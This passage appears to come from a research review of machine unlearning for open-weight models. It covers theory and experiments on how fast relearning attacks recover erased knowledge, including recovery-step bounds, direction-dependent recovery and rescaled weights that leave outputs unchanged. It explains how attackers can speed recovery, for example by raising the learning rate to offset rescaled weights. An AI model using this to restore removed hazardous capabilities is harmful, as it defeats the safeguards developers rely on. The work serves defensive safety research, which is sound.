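In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, the most heavily fine-tuned model relearned most of the deleted rules more slowly than a new network learned them. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the new network didn't know the rules either. Either the fine-tuned model had become less plastic, or retraining also had to reverse the suppression of its output.

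An oracle partly guards against this error, because it shows how slowly a healthy network learns the material from scratch. The model trained with UNDO at its strongest setting relearned the material about as slowly as its oracle learned it, and a large loss of plasticity would probably have made it slower than the oracle.

If no oracle exists, a researcher can fine-tune the original, unlearned and defended models on the same harmless task, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and compare their learning curves. Checking with T takes even less work, because the attack already trains the model on the facts in T. If accuracy on T rises as fast as in the original model while accuracy on V stays low, slow learning can't explain the low accuracy on V.

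## What theory says about force and recovery time

The simplest model of relearning has a single weight. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, analyse a model whose output is just the number θ, with loss ½(θ − y)² on the unwanted answer y. Suppose that unlearning has pushed θ away from y, and an attacker uses gradient descent with step size γ to bring it back. Each step covers a fraction γ of the remaining distance, so it multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)²:

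$$L_s = (1-\gamma)^{2s} L_0, \qquad s = \frac{\log(L_0/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\gamma)}$$

Here L₀ is the forget loss after unlearning, and s is the number of steps the attacker needs to bring that loss down to ε. Recovery time grows only with the logarithm of L₀. With γ = 0.1, a tenfold higher forget loss adds about 11 steps to the attack, whether the loss rises from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

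Capability can fall much faster than recovery time rises. In the invented example below, the same weight also supports an ability the model should keep, and the harm to that ability grows with the square of the distance. The last two columns show the number of steps needed to bring the forget loss down to 0.05.

| Distance moved | Forget loss | Harm to retained ability | Steps, gradient descent | Steps of fixed length 0.1 |
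|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 3.2 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 29 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 33 | 97 |

The fixed-length steps roughly imitate the Adam optimiser. Pushing harder delays this attacker more, but a hundredfold increase in harm makes recovery only 14 times as long. The attacker can also shorten recovery by taking larger steps.

Deep networks differ from this illustration. Language models train on cross-entropy, whose gradient stops growing once the right answer is very improbable. Beyond that point, the number of recovery steps can grow linearly with the forget loss rather than logarithmically. Very strong unlearning can also leave the model in a state that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reverse, as in the collapsed models that Xu and colleagues could not restore.

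A network also has billions of weights, and its loss is steeper in some directions than in others. If unlearning makes a small change δ₀ to the weights, and the model then goes through n steps of fine-tuning, what remains of the change is approximately:

$$\delta_n \approx (I - \eta H_{n-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_0)\,\delta_0$$

Here η is the learning rate, and each H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that step. Rosati and colleagues use a formula like this to explain how later training can shrink or redirect the effect of earlier training. A product of matrices replaces the single factor 1 − γ, and it can erase a change quickly in one direction while barely affecting it in another.

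The logarithmic dependence still holds under weaker conditions. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the gradient stays large enough relative to the remaining loss throughout the attack, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημ, where μ measures how strong the gradient is. The maximum number of steps the attacker needs therefore depends only logarithmically on unlearning strength, but it grows about tenfold if μ is ten times smaller. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound on recovery time, it can prove that a model is fragile but not that it is robust.

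### Bounds on delay and on lost ability

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure recovery by the area between the forget loss during relearning and its lowest possible value. For a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that under gradient descent:

$$0 \le \text{delay} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_u) - L_{\min}\big)$$

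The weights after unlearning are θ_u, and the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget loss at θ_u are λ₁ and λ_d. Their ratio, λ₁/λ_d, is the condition number, which measures how much the curvature varies between directions.

Here the bound is proportional to the excess forget loss, which seems to favour stronger unlearning much more than the logarithmic result does. The results differ because this one measures area rather than steps. In the one-weight model, a tenfold higher starting loss makes the area ten times larger, but the attacker needs only 11 more steps. This is also an upper bound, so raising it doesn't guarantee any delay. In a large network, the smallest curvature is usually close to zero, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

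Tran and Woo's method combines gradient ascent with repeated shrinking of the model's weights and added noise. They prove a second upper bound, on the error on retained data, which rises with the weight given to gradient ascent and the amount of noise. The two bounds resemble a robustness–utility frontier, since more force raises both the possible delay and the possible loss of ability. But a model can be far below either bound, so the theorems don't show that delay and loss of ability must occur together.

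In Tran and Woo's image-classification tests, the method delayed relearning for a long time and kept good accuracy. But when they unlearned nudity in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used the Adam optimizer for the relearning attack, adding gradient ascent and noise to two existing methods made relearning slightly faster. They attribute this to Adam.

Their figures also fit a frontier. They compared four versions of each of the two existing methods, and within each method, the more a version harmed unrelated images, the more slowly it relearned. But the delays within each method differed by less than 5%, so this is weak evidence.

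Whether forgetting requires a loss of ability may depend on when the model learned the material. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, proves that a model can forget knowledge added by fine-tuning without losing ability, because the weights from before the fine-tuning already meet this criterion. For knowledge from pretraining, it proves under certain assumptions that forgetting always causes some loss of ability.

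If those earlier weights never held the knowledge, they are also as robust as an oracle, so a developer who kept them faces no trade-off. This applies to TOFU, which tests facts about invented authors, but not to WMDP, which tests knowledge from pretraining. The second proof sets a minimum capability loss for forgetting, but it doesn't show that losing more than the minimum slows relearning.

### Fast and slow directions

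MCU, which made unlearning harder to reverse with almost no loss of MMLU accuracy, rests on two theorems about directions in a model's activations. Let v_k be one of these directions and σ_k² the variance of the forget-set activations along it. The first theorem of Xiao and colleagues gives the average squared shift after m steps of unlearning, apart from a small noise term:

$$E_f\left[\langle h_u - h_o, v_k \rangle^2\right] \propto m\,\sigma_k^2$$

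Unlearning moves the activations from h_o to h_u in a series of steps. The size of each step depends on the current activations, so the push is largest in the directions where they vary most. The derivation treats the steps as independent, so their squared sizes add up, and taking four times as many steps only doubles the typical total shift.

The second theorem gives the fraction of that shift that an attack undoes in n steps, where h_r stands for the activations after relearning and c is a constant:

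$$\frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k \rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k \rangle} \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n)$$

Linear regression behaves similarly, since gradient descent learns fastest along the input directions that vary most. Suppose the attack has recovered 95% of the shift along the dominant direction, so cσ²n is about 3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, cσ²n is about 0.03, and the attack has recovered about 3% of the shift. The attacker would need a hundred times as many steps to recover 95% there.

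The size of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. Pushing harder moves the activations further, but an attack of the same length undoes the same fraction of the movement. For example, suppose that unlearning shifts the activations by 10 units along the dominant direction and by 1 unit along the minor one, which is the ratio that the first theorem predicts:

| Unlearning | Shift: dominant | Shift: minor | Left after attack: dominant | Left after attack: minor |
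|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Twice as strong | 20 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.94 |
| Redirected | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.7 |

Doubling the push leaves twice as much shift after the same number of fine-tuning steps, but an attacker can remove the extra shift along the dominant direction with about 23% more steps. Redirecting the original push away from that direction preserves nearly all of the shift. The remaining shift protects the model only if the unwanted answers depend on the direction it lies in, which the theorems don't establish.

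Both theorems assume that activations change in proportion to changes in the weights. Xiao and colleagues also assume that a training step on one text affects another text's activations equally in all directions. They expect these assumptions to be reasonable when the learning rate and number of steps are modest, and argue that fragile unlearning happens in this range because stronger training destroys retained abilities. The prediction that stronger unlearning doesn't change the fraction recovered therefore applies to usable models. It doesn't cover the extreme unlearning at which Xu and colleagues found permanent forgetting.

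The second theorem is also less rigorously proved than the first. Its proof derives the size of the relearning gradients along each direction, but gives little justification for the claim that activations return exponentially to their original values. Measured recovery is higher along dominant directions than minor ones, as the formula predicts, so the formula is a useful model of relearning even if it isn't strictly proven.

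Xiao and colleagues add an argument for why even a long attack may not restore the minor directions. Let ρ be the share of variance along a direction that texts on the same topic have in common. For a batch of B texts, the ratio of signal to noise in the relearning gradient is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With 16 texts, the ratio is 12 if ρ is 0.9 but only 0.4 if ρ is 0.01. Training on related facts therefore moves the model steadily back along the dominant directions but produces mostly noise along the minor ones. This argument applies to facts outside the attacker's training data, as in retraining on T. An attacker who has the forgotten texts can learn their details directly.

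A separate analysis reaches a similar result for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. Models of these graphs represent each entity by a vector. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, study what happens when developers go on training such a model after deleting some facts. In their linear approximation, the share of an edit that survives along each direction is:

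$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{\kappa}{\lambda + \kappa}$$

A large λ means the direction strongly affects the facts in the later training data, and κ shrinks as that training gets longer. Again, the surviving share doesn't depend on the size of the edit.

An unlearning method makes the model forget a fact by moving the vectors of the entities in that fact, which also makes the model worse at true facts about the same entities. Later training restores those true facts by moving the vectors back, which also restores the forgotten fact. In this case, harm to retained knowledge makes the forgetting easier to reverse. Sondej and Yang gave a similar explanation for language models.

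Fazel and colleagues used this analysis to design a method that favours edits that later training reverses less. They measured how much more of the forgotten knowledge returned in the edited model than in an oracle given the same further training. Their method reduced this excess by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest earlier method for knowledge graphs, and better preserved the facts meant to be kept.

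### Retracing the erasure in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can see which weights hold a piece of knowledge and track how those weights change. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. Each formula has several clauses, each true when all its variables are true, and the network has to detect whether at least one clause is true. Each clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights, so a clause can stand for one piece of knowledge.

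They erased a clause in three ways. One was gradient ascent. For task vectors, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to copy the original on the other clauses. They chose the settings that best removed the clause and preserved the others, then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs. The table shows how often the network again recognised at least 80% of the cases in which the erased clause was true.

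| Method | Trained on erased clause | Trained on other clauses, no shared variables | Trained on other clauses, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 6% |

Training on other clauses often restored the erased one, especially when the clauses shared variables. Gradient ascent and task vectors had left the original pattern of weights almost unchanged, whereas the distilled network had a different one. The distilled network did not recover the erased clause even when trained on all the clauses, including that one. The settings were chosen to preserve the other clauses in every case, so the distilled network probably didn't resist recovery because it had lost more of its retained ability.

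Kodama and colleagues then compared the weight changes during fine-tuning with those during erasure. For the erased clause, 98% to 100% of the movement during training on unrelated clauses was along the line of the erasure. Random movement would put only about 30% to 40% along that line for clauses of four to eight variables. The match was less consistent for the other clauses after gradient ascent. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to retrace the erasure rather than just disturbing it at random.

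This measure doesn't distinguish movement back along the line from movement further out. The variables in a clause are also interchangeable, so many kinds of training might move their weights together and produce a high score. The return of the clause itself is better evidence that the weights moved back. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

Longer training may also replace the original pattern, though much more slowly than distillation. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, slow random drift eventually erased the internal representations. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, sped up the erasure, while a penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it.

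That penalty could be one source of a real trade-off. Holding the weights near their original values is a common way to protect useful abilities, but it may also preserve the structure an attacker needs. A developer who drops this protection may lose some capability, although the loss comes from weight drift rather than from pushing harder on the forget set.

### Identical outputs, different learning speeds

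Deeb and Roger treat removing information from the weights as the goal of unlearning. Rosati and colleagues ask whether achieving that goal would guarantee slow relearning. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other.

One of their examples is a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx, where x is either 1 or −1. The unwanted ability is to return x. If a = 0, the output is zero whatever the value of b, so it contains no information about the right answer. If b = 1, a single gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1 and fully restores the ability. If b = 0, the gradient is also zero, so gradient descent never changes either weight. The two models have identical outputs and therefore the same capability cost, but only the first recovers under this attack.

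Values of b between 0 and 1 give speeds in between. If the attacker trains only a, the effective learning rate is the chosen rate multiplied by b², so making b ten times smaller slows learning a hundredfold. Rosati and colleagues confirmed this with a small classifier for news topics attached to a frozen language model. At every scale, the released classifier gave exactly the same outputs, which contained no information about the topic.

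| Scale of the frozen weights | Median steps to 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | More than 500 |

An attacker can easily undo this slowness by raising the learning rate by the right amount, which gives exactly the same training run as at full scale. The apparent robustness therefore comes from attacking with a learning rate that is too low for the model. The pair of zero weights is no safer, since a small random change to b would let learning begin.

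In large networks, making some weights larger and others smaller can similarly leave every output unchanged. This rules out any guarantee based only on the information a model contains. All the rescaled copies contain the same information, so a guaranteed minimum number of attack steps would have to hold for the copy that learns fastest. If an attacker can rescale the weights easily, the developer's choice of copy gives little protection.

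Rosati and colleagues also tested a small BERT model that had unlearned how to tell two news topics apart. In a single run, it took 280 steps to relearn them, while a rescaled copy with the same outputs took 25. Across three runs, the unlearned model took 252 steps on average, while a pretrained model that had never been trained on the news task took 75. Slow relearning therefore didn't show that the unlearned model had less relevant knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, because the model without news training was also much worse at the topics that the unlearned model had kept.

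The same reasoning applies to filtering the pretraining data. Leaving out a harmful dataset ensures that the weights contain no information about that dataset, but harmless data may still teach the model features that make the harmful task easy to learn. Rosati and colleagues argue that the recovery gap between the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* may be partly due to how the weights were scaled, rather than to filtering alone.

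They restrict this conclusion to their runs and attack budget. Their attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so their results don't show whether a longer attack would close the gap. Their broader result is a limit on what removing information can guarantee, though they accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack.

A guarantee of slow relearning would have to limit how much progress any permitted attack could make at every step, even if the attacker rescaled the weights or changed the learning rate. A capability score can't provide this guarantee, because it depends only on the model's outputs before the attack. In theory, then, unlearning could be robust with little loss of capability, or it could ruin a model and still be quick to reverse. A tradeoff between robustness and capability could still appear in practice if existing methods can't make the changes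 that fine-tuning reverses slowly without harming other abilities.
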